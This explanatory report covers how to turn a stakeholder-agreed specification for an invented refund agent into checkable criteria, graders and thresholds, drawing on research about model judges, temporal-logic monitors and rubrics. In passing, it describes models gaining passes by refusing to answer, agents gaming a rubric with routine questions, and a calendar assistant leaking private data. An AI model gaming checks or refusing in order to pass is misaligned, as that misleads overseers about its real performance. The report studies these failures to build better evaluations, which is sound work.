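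A simulation is more useful for finding conflicts than for reaching agreement. If simulated finance and support agents disagree about late returns, the retailer can raise the issue with the real departments. The retailer should be more cautious about letting the model write the final wording. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people and agents developed shared descriptions in a game. Groups made up mostly of agents reached strong consensus, but their descriptions were more abstract and less informative. A game is very different from a refund policy, but abstract wording can hide a disagreement, as the word "fair" could for finance and customers.

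### Testing the agreement on fresh cases

Real stakeholders can test for such hidden disagreements by applying the specification to conversations that nobody discussed during the negotiation. Each party independently marks every conversation as acceptable or not, and then they compare their verdicts.

Suppose support and finance each judge 100 of the refund agent's conversations. The numbers are invented.

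| | Finance accepts | Finance rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support accepts | 70 | 9 | 79 |
| Support rejects | 9 | 12 | 21 |
| Total | 79 | 21 | 100 |

They agree on 82 conversations, which sounds good. But both accept most conversations, so they would often agree even if they gave their verdicts at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each department accepts. Each accepts 79% and rejects 21%, so p_e = 0.79² + 0.21² ≈ 0.67. Kappa is therefore (0.82 − 0.67) / (1 − 0.67), or about 0.46 when calculated with unrounded intermediate figures. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, so the two departments achieved less than half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

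Of the 30 conversations that at least one department rejected, both rejected only 12. If the agent's failure rate depends on who is grading, the retailer can't tell whether the agent is meeting the agreed standard.

With 100 conversations, a standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval for kappa from about 0.23 to 0.68, so a small improvement after a rewrite of the specification may be luck. Kappa also depends on the mix of cases. If the departments had both accepted 41 conversations, both rejected 41 and still disagreed on 18, raw agreement would still be 82% but kappa would be 0.64. A fair comparison of two versions of a specification therefore needs similar sets of cases. The parties may also agree because they share a mistake, or because the specification is so loose that almost anything passes.

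### What split verdicts reveal

The split cases are the most useful part of the test because they show where the specification needs work. Zhang and colleagues looked for such cases on a large scale in October 2025. They had models write requests that forced a choice between two values, such as following instructions and serving a business's interests, then measured how far the answers from twelve models diverged. They also had Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judge whether answers from OpenAI's models complied with OpenAI's specification.

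Across 5,000 responses, pairs of these judges agreed between 67.5% and 76.8% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement among three or more judges, was 0.42. A rough calculation gives the same value. Pairs agreed 72% of the time on average, and the judges flagged about 40% of responses on average, so chance agreement was about 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, and kappa was about (0.72 − 0.52) / 0.48 = 0.42.

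Zhang and colleagues examined the disagreements and attribute most of them to different readings of the specification rather than to oversights. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. o3 passed the answer because it contained nothing false, while Claude failed it because leaving out established science made it inaccurate. The specification did not make clear whether an omission counts as an inaccuracy. In another, Claude accepted an educational example of how a bank assesses loans, while o3 rejected it for lacking a disclaimer. No judge was consistently the strictest, so adjusting for harsh or lenient judges would not have removed the disagreements.

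Another warning sign was that all five OpenAI models sometimes failed the compliance check on the same request. This happened on 1.1% of a random sample of requests, but on 5.1% of requests where the models' answers diverged widely, perhaps because no answer to some of those requests could pass. On other requests, very different answers all passed. When asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, some models only refused, while others also suggested safer alternatives, and the specification gave the judges no basis for preferring the more helpful answers.

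The researchers designed their requests to be difficult, so 0.42 is not an estimate for everyday conversations. The judges were also models, and people might read the same text differently. A company can still examine its own split cases in the same way.

Suppose the retailer finds that 11 of its 18 split conversations turn on the words "regular customer". Support counts anyone who has had an account for years, and finance counts only people who order often. The groups settle on an account at least two years old with at least five orders, then repeat the test on new conversations, because everyone has now discussed the old ones. The invented scenario they finally agree on has these main rules:

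- The agent verifies the customer's identity before opening an account or order record.
- The order record serves as proof of purchase, so the customer needs no receipt.
- The agent may refund up to £100 within 30 days of delivery, or 37 days for a regular customer.
- An employee takes over above £100, when the identity check fails, or whenever the customer asks.
- Before refusing, the agent asks what happened. It explains any refusal, and it records a reason for every decision.

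### Keeping the agreement

An agreement can lapse as staff leave, prices rise or a new kind of dispute appears. Boehm's software linked each agreement to the win conditions and arguments behind it, so later staff could see why a rule existed. His team also experimented with software that could reopen a negotiation when it detected a breach of the agreement.

Boehm reports successful use of WinWin in more than 100 negotiations, but his own group developed the method, and the negotiations came from university courses in which student teams built systems for real clients. Industry users found the third version too rigid. For example, to correct a typing error in an item locked for voting, they had to copy all the locked items into a new set.

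There is less research on this for agents. Ge and colleagues' survey included only 26 papers on requirements, compared with 215 on testing. Those 26 include methods for interviewing stakeholders and for enforcing rules that have already been supplied. Ge and colleagues found little on how stakeholders reconcile conflicts, agree on revisions, or check a change against behaviour they had already accepted. A retailer would have to borrow its negotiation method from ordinary software projects and find out for itself how well it works. It can at least repeat the test on fresh conversations whenever a rule changes, though the graders' own standards may have changed too.

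## How does an agreed scenario become criteria that can be checked?

The rules that the retailer's four groups agreed on are still prose. Somebody has to turn each one into checkable criteria and decide how many failures the retailer will accept.

### From a sentence to a criterion

The first step is to split the specification into single obligations, because an agent can meet one obligation in a sentence and fail another. For example, "It explains any refusal, and it records a reason for every decision" contains two. An agent that files a careful note for the auditors but tells the customer only "Sorry, we can't help" has met the second obligation but not the first.

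Splitting a specification into criteria tends to expose gaps in it. A language model can help find them, but it will miss some. *SLR-Eval* (2026) gave 23 AI agents early design proposals for software such as Linux and Kubernetes, and compared their criticisms and corrections with those of the projects' own reviewers. Of the reviewers' points, 35.6% were not raised by any of the agents.

The retailer then sorts the obligations into outcomes (an eligible customer gets the money), limits (the agent never pays out more than £100) and conduct (the agent asks what happened before refusing). The payment system shows whether the money went out, the tool calls show how much the agent tried to pay, and the messages show whether it asked what happened before refusing.

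Each obligation also needs an indicator that somebody or something can read. For a construct such as fairness, the retailer can start from the candidate indicators in its Context Brief. For other obligations, the choice depends on how much of the trace a check has to take in. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) divides rules for agents into four classes:

- Some rules need only the current tool call, such as the £100 limit.
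- Some need data from earlier in the trace, such as whose identity the agent checked.
- Some also need a clock, for instance if an identity check were to expire after 15 minutes.
- Some depend on what a text means, which a program that reads only the structure of a trace can't judge.

The pass condition has to state when a criterion applies, or an agent may pass by doing nothing. Elkoussy and Perez (2026) asked models to find functions in software projects. They used *AgentLTL*, a language for writing rules about traces, to require that every file path, identifier and number in an answer appear in some tool result. When they told the models to answer only from evidence or refuse, more answers passed, but for the two larger models most of the gain came from refusals, which pass because they contain nothing to check. Similarly, a refund agent that never refuses anyone always satisfies "explains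 any refusal", so the retailer should count only the conversations that contain a refusal.

The next step is to set a threshold. Xia and colleagues suggest setting priorities by the severity of a failure, the sensitivity of the field and the stakeholders' tolerance for risk, then working backwards from the final harm to a threshold. Suppose the retailer receives 10,000 refund requests a month, a wrongful refund costs £40 on average, and finance will accept losses of £8,000 a month. That allows 200 wrongful refunds, or 2% of requests. If 4,000 of the requests don't qualify for a refund, the same 200 are 5% of those, so the criterion must state which share it means. This calculation works for financial losses, but it is much harder to put a price on showing a stranger someone's address, so the groups have to agree on that limit directly.

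Finally, the retailer records which clause each criterion came from and which group it serves. If finance later changes the £100 limit, staff can find every check that depends on it. They can also use the record to find clauses that no criterion covers and criteria that nobody agreed to.

### From losses to limits on tool calls

A specification covers the dangers its writers thought of, but some dangers appear only when an agent combines tools that are harmless on their own. Analysts can look for these with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety method used in aviation and other high-risk industries, which starts from what people stand to lose. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to agents, using a calendar assistant as its example.

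The assistant resolves clashes in a user's diary with three tools, which list events, update an event and send an email. The user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting with Bob. The assistant moves the meeting and emails the affected colleagues. The email reveals the medical appointment, even though the tools all work correctly and no attacker is involved.

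To anticipate such a case, the developers list the stakeholders, including people who never use the assistant. They write down what each stakeholder values and restate each value as a possible loss. They ask which behaviour could cause each loss, such as putting private information in an email, and decide which losses are important enough to address. For each of those, they write a requirement and then a constraint that software can apply to tool calls.

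| Step | User | Other people at the event |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Privacy | Timely communication |
| Loss | Private information leaks | News of a change arrives late |
| Requirement | Emails contain only essential event details, unless the user authorises more | The assistant promptly notifies everyone else attending |
| Constraint on tool calls | No email may contain data private to its recipient, and event details are private to anyone not attending | One email to every attendee directly follows each update |

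The privacy constraint can be checked without judging whether an email's content is sensitive. A filter for sensitive content would have to detect that the appointment's title is medical, and it might also block harmless emails. Software that checks the constraint has to establish that Bob isn't attending the appointment and track which parts of the email came from it, even after the model has reworded them. For this tracking, Doshi and colleagues propose that tools label their data as private or public and that the labels carry over to anything derived from the data.

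A requirement's meaning can also change when it is rewritten as a constraint. Here "promptly" became "directly follows", so an assistant that moves two meetings and then emails everyone a few seconds later meets the requirement but breaks the constraint. Whoever asked for prompt notice should therefore see the final wording too.

Doshi and colleagues sort constraints by how software enforces them, and their four categories also fit the refund agent. Software can block an action (opening a record before the identity check), require one (recording a reason), allow one without confirmation (an eligible refund of up to £100), or ask a person to confirm one. The evidence that this works is preliminary. The researchers built a formal model of the calendar assistant and had a program search every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The search found leaks without the constraints and none with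 them, but the researchers had not yet tried the method on a working agent.

STPA can also produce more hazards than anyone can turn into criteria. In one example, *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) identified 20 stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. A language model could suggest hazards for all the losses in a few minutes for under $2, but people still have to decide which hazards matter.

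### Rules about the order of events

Many obligations concern what must happen before or after something else. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) expresses these in linear temporal logic, a notation engineers use to state how hardware and software must behave over time. It adds operators such as □ ("always"), ◇ ("now or at some later step") and U ("until") to the usual "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬).

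One of their customer-service examples is "Do not ship the product until after payment is confirmed." The retailer's identity rule has the same form:

□¬open ∨ (¬open U verified)

Here "open" is true at a step where the agent opens an account or order record, and "verified" is true at the step where the customer passes the identity check. The formula requires that the agent either never opens a record or opens none until the customer has passed the check. The first half is needed because "until" alone requires that the customer eventually passes the check. Without the first half, a conversation with someone who only wanted the shop's opening hours would count as a breach.

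The formula doesn't specify whose record the agent opens, so it would miss the case of the two Maria Gonzalezes. Elkoussy and Perez's language can specify this because it allows rules of the form "for every customer".

Alamdari and colleagues' monitor, TRAC, checks a formula in two stages. First, a labeller, which can be ordinary code or a language model, records which of the named events occurred at each step. Then a program rewrites the formula to state what the rest of the trace must still satisfy. If the agent greets the customer at step 1, the customer hasn't yet passed the check and the agent hasn't opened the record, so the formula stays the same and the verdict is "not violated or satisfied yet". If the customer passes the check at step 2, nothing remains to be satisfied and the verdict becomes "satisfied". If the agent opens the record at step 2 instead, the verdict becomes "violated",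 and nothing the agent does later can change it.

The retailer has to decide how to count conversations that end with the first verdict unchanged. Under the identity rule, such a conversation passes because the agent opened no record. Under a rule that an explanation must follow every refusal, every conversation ends with that verdict, because the monitor can't rule out another refusal later. Such a conversation should fail only if a refusal is still unexplained at the end, which the rewritten formula shows. Software can enforce the identity rule by stopping the agent before it opens a record, but, as Elkoussy and Perez point out, it can't establish that a required event, such as an explanation, is missing until the run is over.

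Alamdari and colleagues tested TRAC on logs from simulated tasks such as delivering parcels and cooking a meal. With a small language model as labeller, TRAC matched or beat much larger models that judged the whole log unaided. Giving those larger models the correct events for each step didn't reliably help, so they seem to have struggled to reason about the order of events. In a separate test with made-up events, smaller models began to make mistakes when two related events were about ten steps apart. The largest models could handle simple rules even over long gaps, but not complicated rules.

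The comparison somewhat favours TRAC. The researchers defined the correct verdicts by running TRAC with perfect labels, so it could err only by mislabelling an event. The judges included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and newer models would probably do better. Even so, there is little reason to use a model to work out an order of events that a short program can determine exactly. The labels deserve more attention, because only about 78% were correct in the parcel logs, compared with 87% to 99% in the other two settings.

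Somebody also has to translate the agreed sentences into formulas, and a vague sentence may have no obvious translation. If a formula is wrong, an agent can comply with it perfectly and still not do what was agreed. The people who agreed on the sentence may not be able to read the formula, but they can check it by looking at a few traces that it passes and a few that it fails.

### Yes-or-no items for what code cannot check

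Code can detect that the agent sent a message after refusing, but not whether the message explained anything. To judge qualities like this, graders use a rubric, which is a set of explicit criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rubrics that ask for one overall judgement, those that score several qualities separately, and those made up of yes-or-no items. Yes-or-no items are usually the best fit for an agreement between several parties, because graders who disagree about whether the agent asked what happened can look at the message, whereas graders who give "fairness" a 3 and a 4 have little to discuss.

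*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how to write such items. It presents 2,593 items for judging AI systems' answers to 101 research questions. For each question, one person drafted the items, a second reviewed them and worked with the first until both were satisfied, and a third then checked them independently. Some items describe errors and carry negative weights. The scheme also separates mandatory items, which an answer must meet to be adequate, from optional ones.

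The researchers then measured how closely model judges matched human graders, using the F1 score, where 1 is a perfect match. Yes-or-no verdicts scored between 0.72 and 0.76. Allowing a third verdict, "partially satisfied", lowered the scores to between 0.53 and 0.57. Part of that drop is automatic, since two graders are less likely to choose the same verdict when they have more options, but they can also disagree about what counts as partial. Adding short examples to the items raised agreement by one to three points. Having a language model expand the wording lowered it to between 0.51 and 0.56.

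Using language models more carefully doesn't remove the need for people either. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had a model reword only the rubric items that five model judges disagreed on most. On a set of news summaries, agreement among the judges rose from 0.58 to 0.65 on Krippendorff's alpha, but their agreement with human experts didn't measurably change. On medical conversations and general dialogue, neither kind of agreement improved by the standard Han and Kim had set in advance. A retailer that reworded its rubric this way might end up with model judges that agree on a reading none of its four groups intended.

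A good item covers one thing and includes an example of each verdict. With "Was the agent fair before refusing?", the grader has to decide what fairness means. "Before refusing, did the agent ask the customer what happened?" is much easier to apply, especially with a note that "What went wrong with the kettle?" counts and "Do you have a receipt?" does not.

### One sentence, worked through

In the invented refund case, the sentence "It explains any refusal, and it records a reason for every decision" leads to three criteria, with thresholds that are also invented.

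| | Code check | Temporal rule | Rubric item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Record a reason | Explain any refusal | Explain any refusal |
| Indicator | The tool call that closes the claim | The order of refusal and explanation | The text of the explanation |
| Pass condition | The reason field contains one of the retailer's listed reasons | □(refuse → ◇explain) | "Did the agent name the rule that the claim failed, and the fact that made it fail?" |
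| Counted over | Every decision | Conversations with a refusal | Conversations with a refusal |
| Threshold | 100% | At least 98% | At least 90% |
| Serves | Compliance | Customers | Customers |

The temporal rule requires the agent to explain every refusal, either at the same step or at a later one. "We can't refund this because of our policy" might satisfy that rule, but it fails the rubric item. "The kettle arrived 41 days ago, and our limit is 30" satisfies both.

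The threshold for giving a listed reason is 100% because the retailer's software can reject any decision without one, so a lower result would mean that the software is faulty. The 98% threshold leaves room for labelling mistakes and for customers who close the chat before the explanation arrives. The 90% threshold is a choice about how many poor explanations customers should have to put up with, so the groups should negotiate it rather than let an engineer set it alone.

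The retailer could also compare the recorded reason with the one the agent gave the customer. If the agent records "outside the time limit" but tells the customer that a receipt was missing, it passes the code check but misleads the customer. Its explanation also contradicts the rule that no receipt is needed.

### Choosing the test cases

Before release, the retailer has no live conversations to grade, so it has to write test cases. Xia and colleagues make this the second of four steps in evaluation-driven development, after planning the evaluation from users' goals, legal requirements and the agent's design. In the third step, developers run the test cases before release and keep measuring the agent in live use. In the fourth, they use the results to change the agent. They also use failures from live use to write new test cases.

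One example is a tax assistant. Existing benchmarks test its general skills. Tax codes and case law supply realistic situations, and tax professionals add difficult ones, such as conflicting interpretations of the rules on home offices. A language model can fill in rare cases, such as a business going through a merger.

The refund agent needs at least four kinds of case. The last two columns contain invented figures.

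| Kind of case | Example | Share of expected requests | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | A £30 toaster, returned ten days after delivery | 85% | 96% |
| Missing information | The order record has no delivery date | 8% | 85% |
| Boundary | A £100 refund for a regular customer on day 37 | 5% | 80% |
| Rare and costly | A caller fails the identity check but knows the customer's name and postcode, and pleads for access | 2% | 50% |

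Boundary cases work best in pairs, one on each side of a limit, such as day 37 and day 38, £100 and £100.01, or five orders and four. Writing them can also reveal gaps in the specification. The retailer hasn't decided whether the day of delivery counts as day 0 or day 1, so the first person to write a case for day 30 will have to ask. The groups must also decide what the agent should do when information is missing, such as whether to ask the customer for a missing delivery date or pass the case to an employee.

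It makes sense to write roughly as many rare cases as typical ones, because if the tests matched expected use, only two in a hundred would be rare cases, too few for the retailer to learn much from. But with equal numbers of each kind, the raw pass rate is about 78%, which is misleading. Weighting the results by expected use gives 0.85 × 96 + 0.08 × 85 + 0.05 × 80 + 0.02 × 50, or about 93%, a better estimate of what customers will experience. The weighted figure would fall by only one percentage point if the agent failed every rare and costly case, so the retailer should also report the 50% pass rate on those cases separately.

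### Finding the part that failed

A failed criterion often doesn't show which part of the agent went wrong. The agent may have wrongly paid a refund because it retrieved the wrong order, miscounted the days since delivery or misapplied the rule for regular customers. Souza and Machado (2026), in *Toward Architecture-Aware Evaluation Metrics for LLM Agents*, propose linking each part of an agent to the behaviour it produces, and then to a metric for that behaviour. For example, they would measure how consistent a planner's plans are and how often a tool-using component selects the right tool. They plan to compare this approach with ordinary success rates on public agents but have not yet reported results.

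Many evaluations lack this detail. Xia and colleagues found that 66% of the 134 academic studies they reviewed relied mainly on aggregate measures such as overall success, while 22% examined intermediate steps. Most of those studies predate mid-2024, so practice may have changed. Xia and colleagues also warn that detailed tests cost more and that choosing a meaningful threshold for one small part of an agent is difficult.

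The retailer can avoid the threshold problem by using these metrics only for diagnosis. No group at the retailer asked for a particular rate of correct searches. If the agent searches twice and still gives the right customer the right refund, it has done what the groups agreed on.

### Why one overall score can undo the agreement

With all the criteria in place, it is tempting to average them. Elkoussy and Perez's results show what an average can hide. They score a trace by the weight of the rules it breaks:

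compliance = 1 − (weight of broken rules / weight of all rules)

In one test, seven models had to follow procedures with a fixed order of steps, using simple arithmetic tools. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94% of runs but passed only 15% of the checks on the overall order of its steps. Its average compliance score was still 0.735, largely because it passed about 95% of the other checks, such as whether it chose the right branch and made the right number of calls. That score would be badly misleading in a setting where the order of steps protects someone.

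The same thing could happen with two versions of the refund agent. These figures are invented.

| Criterion | Minimum | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check before opening a record | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Eligible claims refunded | 94% | 95% | 98% |
| Ineligible claims not refunded | 95% | 96% | 97% |
| Refusals properly explained | 90% | 93% | 99% |
| Average | – | 96% | 97% |

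Version B has the higher average, but if every conversation involves a record, it also opens about 600 records a month without checking who is asking. Compliance accepted the other groups' rules on the understanding that this wouldn't happen. Choosing Version B for its higher average would break that agreement, even though no one voted to change it.

Unequal weights help only to a degree. *SLR-Eval* uses them because equal weights would count minor points too much and critical flaws too little. In the refund table, if the other three criteria share the remaining weight equally, the identity check must carry more than about 36% of the total for Version A to score higher. Even then, a future version could open records without a check and recover the lost points by writing better explanations.

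A separate minimum for each criterion prevents such trades, so Version B fails whatever its other results. Sharma and colleagues use mandatory items for a similar purpose. They point out that an overall score of 60% could go to an answer with dangerous gaps in the essentials or to a sound answer that lacks polish.

Weights are still useful for choosing between versions that meet every minimum. The groups should agree on them before seeing the results because, as with the scores for the extra week, anyone who sets them afterwards can choose values that favor a particular version. The retailer can also keep its 8% failure rate as a daily figure, counting a conversation as failed if it breaks any criterion that applies to it, as long as it also shows the results for each criterion.

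## How far can the resulting scores be trusted?

Grading more conversations makes a score more precise, but it doesn't correct a rubric that measures the wrong thing. In the invented refund case, an agent passes the retailer's rubric if it found out what happened before refusing, a criterion chosen because customers wanted a fair hearing. An agent that asked every customer what happened and ignored every answer would score 100% without giving any of them a fair hearing.

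### Does the score measure what people meant?

A score is valid if it supports the conclusions people draw from it. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that people who evaluate AI systems face the same difficulty as social scientists who measure democracy or media bias, because neither can directly observe what they are measuring. They distinguish four levels: everything people might mean by a word such as "fairness", the definition they settle on, the instruments that apply the definition (rubrics, graders and formulas), and the resulting measurements.

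Evaluators often build measures of fairness without first defining it. People who object to a score then can't tell whether they disagree about what fairness is or about how the rubric measures it. If the retailer writes the definition down separately, customers and finance staff can argue about it without reading any grading code.

The paper lists seven kinds of evidence about validity. The last column applies them to the refund agent's fairness score.

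| Kind of validity | What to check | In the invented refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Does the measure look reasonable? | Customers read the rubric item and comment |
| Content | Does it cover the important parts of the concept? | It covers asking, but not whether the answer affected the decision |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other measures of the same thing? | Customers' own ratings of the hearing |
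| Discriminant | Does it differ from measures of other things? | The score shouldn't simply follow politeness |
| Hypothesis | Does it confirm what people already know? | Conversations that staff remember as unfair should score badly |
| Predictive | Does it predict related events? | Low scores should precede complaints |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Developers may add a routine question just to pass |

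Suppose the retailer surveys 200 customers whose claims the agent refused, 100 from conversations that passed the fairness item and 100 from conversations that failed it. If 41 customers in the passing group and 39 in the failing group call the hearing fair, the item captures very little of what customers mean by fairness. The survey leaves out customers who got their money because they would probably call almost any hearing fair.

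Researchers can run similar checks on public benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that if several benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should rise and fall together to some degree.

Few benchmarks come with much evidence of this kind. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the benchmarks had a definition of what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% had evidence of validity, and 16% had uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The reviewers' judgements were also inexact. When a second reviewer coded 46 of the papers, agreement averaged 0.52 on a version of kappa, which corrects for chance. The review did not cover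 companies' private tests, which may be better or worse.

### Code, people and model judges

The retailer can choose among three kinds of grader, each with its own typical errors.

| Grader | Suited to | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Amounts, dates, order of tool calls | Fails good behaviour that its author didn't foresee |
| People | Explanations, tone, unexpected problems | Overlook defects and apply different standards |
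| Model judge | Explanations and tone, in large numbers | Too strict or too lenient, and less reliable on some kinds of trace |

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù and Kazemnejad, 2025) had experts review 1,302 traces of agents using websites and found that the usual rule-based checks under-reported success. On the same traces, *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) found that success rates from rule-based checks differed from human-graded rates by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while those from a model judge differed by 5.9.

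A code check and a judge may also measure different things under the same name. Elkoussy and Perez compared a code check that an answer's details appear in the tool results with a judge that considered every factual claim. The two gave the same verdict on 77.6% of 1,917 traces, but kappa was only 0.09, because both rejected most answers and so would often agree by chance. The code accepted 20.9% of answers and the judge 6.4%, which implies that both accepted the same answer in only about 2.5% of traces.

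People are better than code at noticing problems that nobody listed in advance, but they miss some too. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, had two people independently review 80 conversations with their company's food-ordering agent. One found defects in 15 conversations and the other in nine, with eight in common. They disagreed on eight others, and in seven of those, one reviewer had missed a real defect. People are also poor at mechanical checks, such as whether an answer exceeds a word limit.

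Recent model judges agree with people on most individual rubric items. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), which tests whether agents recover from earlier mistakes, GPT 5.6-Terra agreed with human graders on 90.5% of 4,390 decisions. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate phones, the judge's accuracy depended on the type of item. It made no errors about whether the agent had tapped or swiped, but it erred on 13% to 16% of items about meaning, such as whether the agent had summarised something correctly. A program could check the taps and swipes from a log, so evaluators needed the judge more for the items about meaning, where it was less reliable.

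The evidence a judge receives can matter more than an elaborate method. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested six judging methods with five models on 931 human-labelled traces. Accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%, and the best result came from a simple method that showed the model up to 48 screenshots with balanced instructions. With that method, GPT-5-mini was right 90.8% of the time, compared with 83.8% when given only the final screenshot. The graduate students who labelled the traces agreed 88.4% of the time before discussing their differences, so some of the judges' apparent errors may be debatable.

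An accuracy figure also doesn't show whether a judge is too strict or too lenient. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), people passed 44 of 100 traces. One judge failed 12 of those 44 and passed only two of the other 56, so it would have reported a success rate of 34% instead of 44%. Wang and colleagues found that one of two models they examined closely was mostly too strict and the other mostly too lenient, so a company could raise its agent's score just by choosing a different judge.

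An evaluation can miss a problem that its model judge detected. In one batch of 100 conversations, Zhang, Wang and Lei's automatic release check flagged nothing, while human review confirmed 23 defects. In a set of 220 conversations, the model judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, and 114 of those notes concerned order confirmation or the contents of the cart. But the rubric had scores only for intent, brand voice and personalisation, so the judge recorded 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The release check didn't use the scores and flagged only technical failures and violations of a few fixed rules. The paper's title refers to a release check that caught about one defect in five. Most of that failure came from the design of the rubric and the check, so it doesn't show that model judges overlook four defects in five.

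### Calibrating a model judge

To calibrate a judge, people grade some of the cases that the judge has graded. This gives the judge's sensitivity, the share of good cases that it passes, and its specificity, the share of bad cases that it fails. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use these two rates to correct the judge's pass rate with a formula from epidemiology:

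corrected pass rate = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the refund agent refuses 1,000 claims and the judge passes 90% of its explanations, exactly the agreed minimum. If the judge passes 98% of good explanations but rejects only 60% of bad ones, the corrected rate is (0.90 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.60 − 1), or about 86%, so the agent probably misses the target. As a check, 862 good explanations would produce about 845 passes and 138 bad ones about 55, for a total of 900.

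The two rates are also estimates. If they come from 100 good and 100 bad explanations, Lee and colleagues' method gives a 95% interval from about 81% to 94%, which still includes the 90% target. With a judge this lenient, the retailer could reduce the margin from about 6 points either way to about 5 by ignoring the judge and having people grade 200 refusals chosen at random.

Reusing a calibration on a different agent is riskier. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the test cases differ from the calibration cases, as long as the judge's errors depend only on whether a case is good or bad. That condition often fails. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measures a judge by Youden's J, the denominator of the formula above. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. On biology questions, the judge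 Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for another's. Comparing the two models with one shared calibration produced a confident estimate that pointed in the wrong direction.

Judges may miss more of an agent's successes when its traces are long. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of the AgentRewardBench traces, without rerunning it. In that analysis, three judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest third of traces, but only 18% to 48% among the longest. Long traces may differ in other ways, such as task difficulty, so length may not be the cause. Even so, if a new version of the refund agent holds longer conversations, its score could fall because the judge marks more of the successful ones as failures.

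Ameur and colleagues recommend having people regrade a random sample from each agent. In a simple version, the judge grades all 1,000 refusals and people regrade 200 of them. If the judge passed 11 that people failed and failed 3 that people passed, it overstated the pass rate by 8 in 200, or 4 percentage points, and the corrected figure is again 86%. This works even if the judge errs more on long conversations, because the random sample contains them in roughly the same proportion as the full set.

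| Use of 200 human labels | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Estimate the judge's error rates from 100 good and 100 bad explanations, then correct its score | ±6 points |
| Grade 200 random refusals and ignore the judge | ±5 points |
| Regrade 200 random refusals and correct the judge's score by the average difference | ±4 points |

In a partly simulated comparison of four agents, Ameur and colleagues found that using a single pair of error rates for all four put one agent's estimated success rate off by 24.5 points. This method never ranked the agents correctly in 250 repetitions. With random audits, the largest bias was below 0.3 points. They built the comparison to show the problem, so errors in ordinary use may be smaller, but a random audit guards against them and costs little for a retailer that already employs graders.

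All these methods treat the human labels as correct. If the graders' idea of fairness differs from the customers', even a perfectly calibrated judge will reproduce the graders' mistake.

### When grading changes the criteria

Graders may also change their minds about what they are looking for. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "criteria drift" for this. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading outputs helps them work out their criteria. Criteria drift is a change in the grading standard, unlike the drift defined earlier.

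The finding comes from a study of nine professionals who had built products on language models. Each spent up to 40 minutes with EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, writes checks for those criteria and compares the results with the user's grades. The supplied task was to judge how well GPT-3.5 Turbo had picked out up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each of 100 tweets.

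Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of error, and the same five reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two of them began by failing any output that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most entries be proper nouns. One of these two also twice gave a bad grade to output they didn't think was bad, just to stay consistent with earlier grades.

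Adding a criterion can fix an omission, but the change from "all" to "most" lowered the standard to fit the model's output. Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria would ever settle completely, even with more time. Nine people in one short session can't establish that, but they show how quickly experienced developers revise their standards.

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) separated the criteria people write before seeing outputs from those they write afterwards. Five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, ten people who had used such professionals' help and five language models each wrote criteria for three requests, such as one for advice on losing weight. They then read three answers to each request and revised or added to their criteria.

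The new criteria partly confirmed criteria drift. One dietitian banned the paleo diet and carb cycling only after an answer had recommended them. But the groups' criteria also became more alike, because everyone began to write about features of the answers they saw, such as bullet points and an encouraging tone. Szymanski and colleagues therefore ask how much of the change is genuine criteria drift and how much is overfitting, where a standard becomes too closely tied to the examples people have seen.

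Their study can't separate the two, because they asked participants to revise or add criteria after reading the answers and had no comparison group that simply took more time to think. They also did not test whether the revised criteria led to better grading. They do show that experts can state much of their professional knowledge before seeing any output. The dietitians, for instance, set limits for sugar and protein from the request alone.

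A company can therefore fix some criteria early and leave others open. In the refund case, the identity check, the £100 limit and the minimum pass rates come from the agreement, so nobody should relax them just because the agent struggles to meet them. The definition of "properly explained" can wait until the graders have read a batch of trial conversations. If a grader then asks whether "outside our returns window" counts as naming the rule, the groups can decide and add the example to the rubric.

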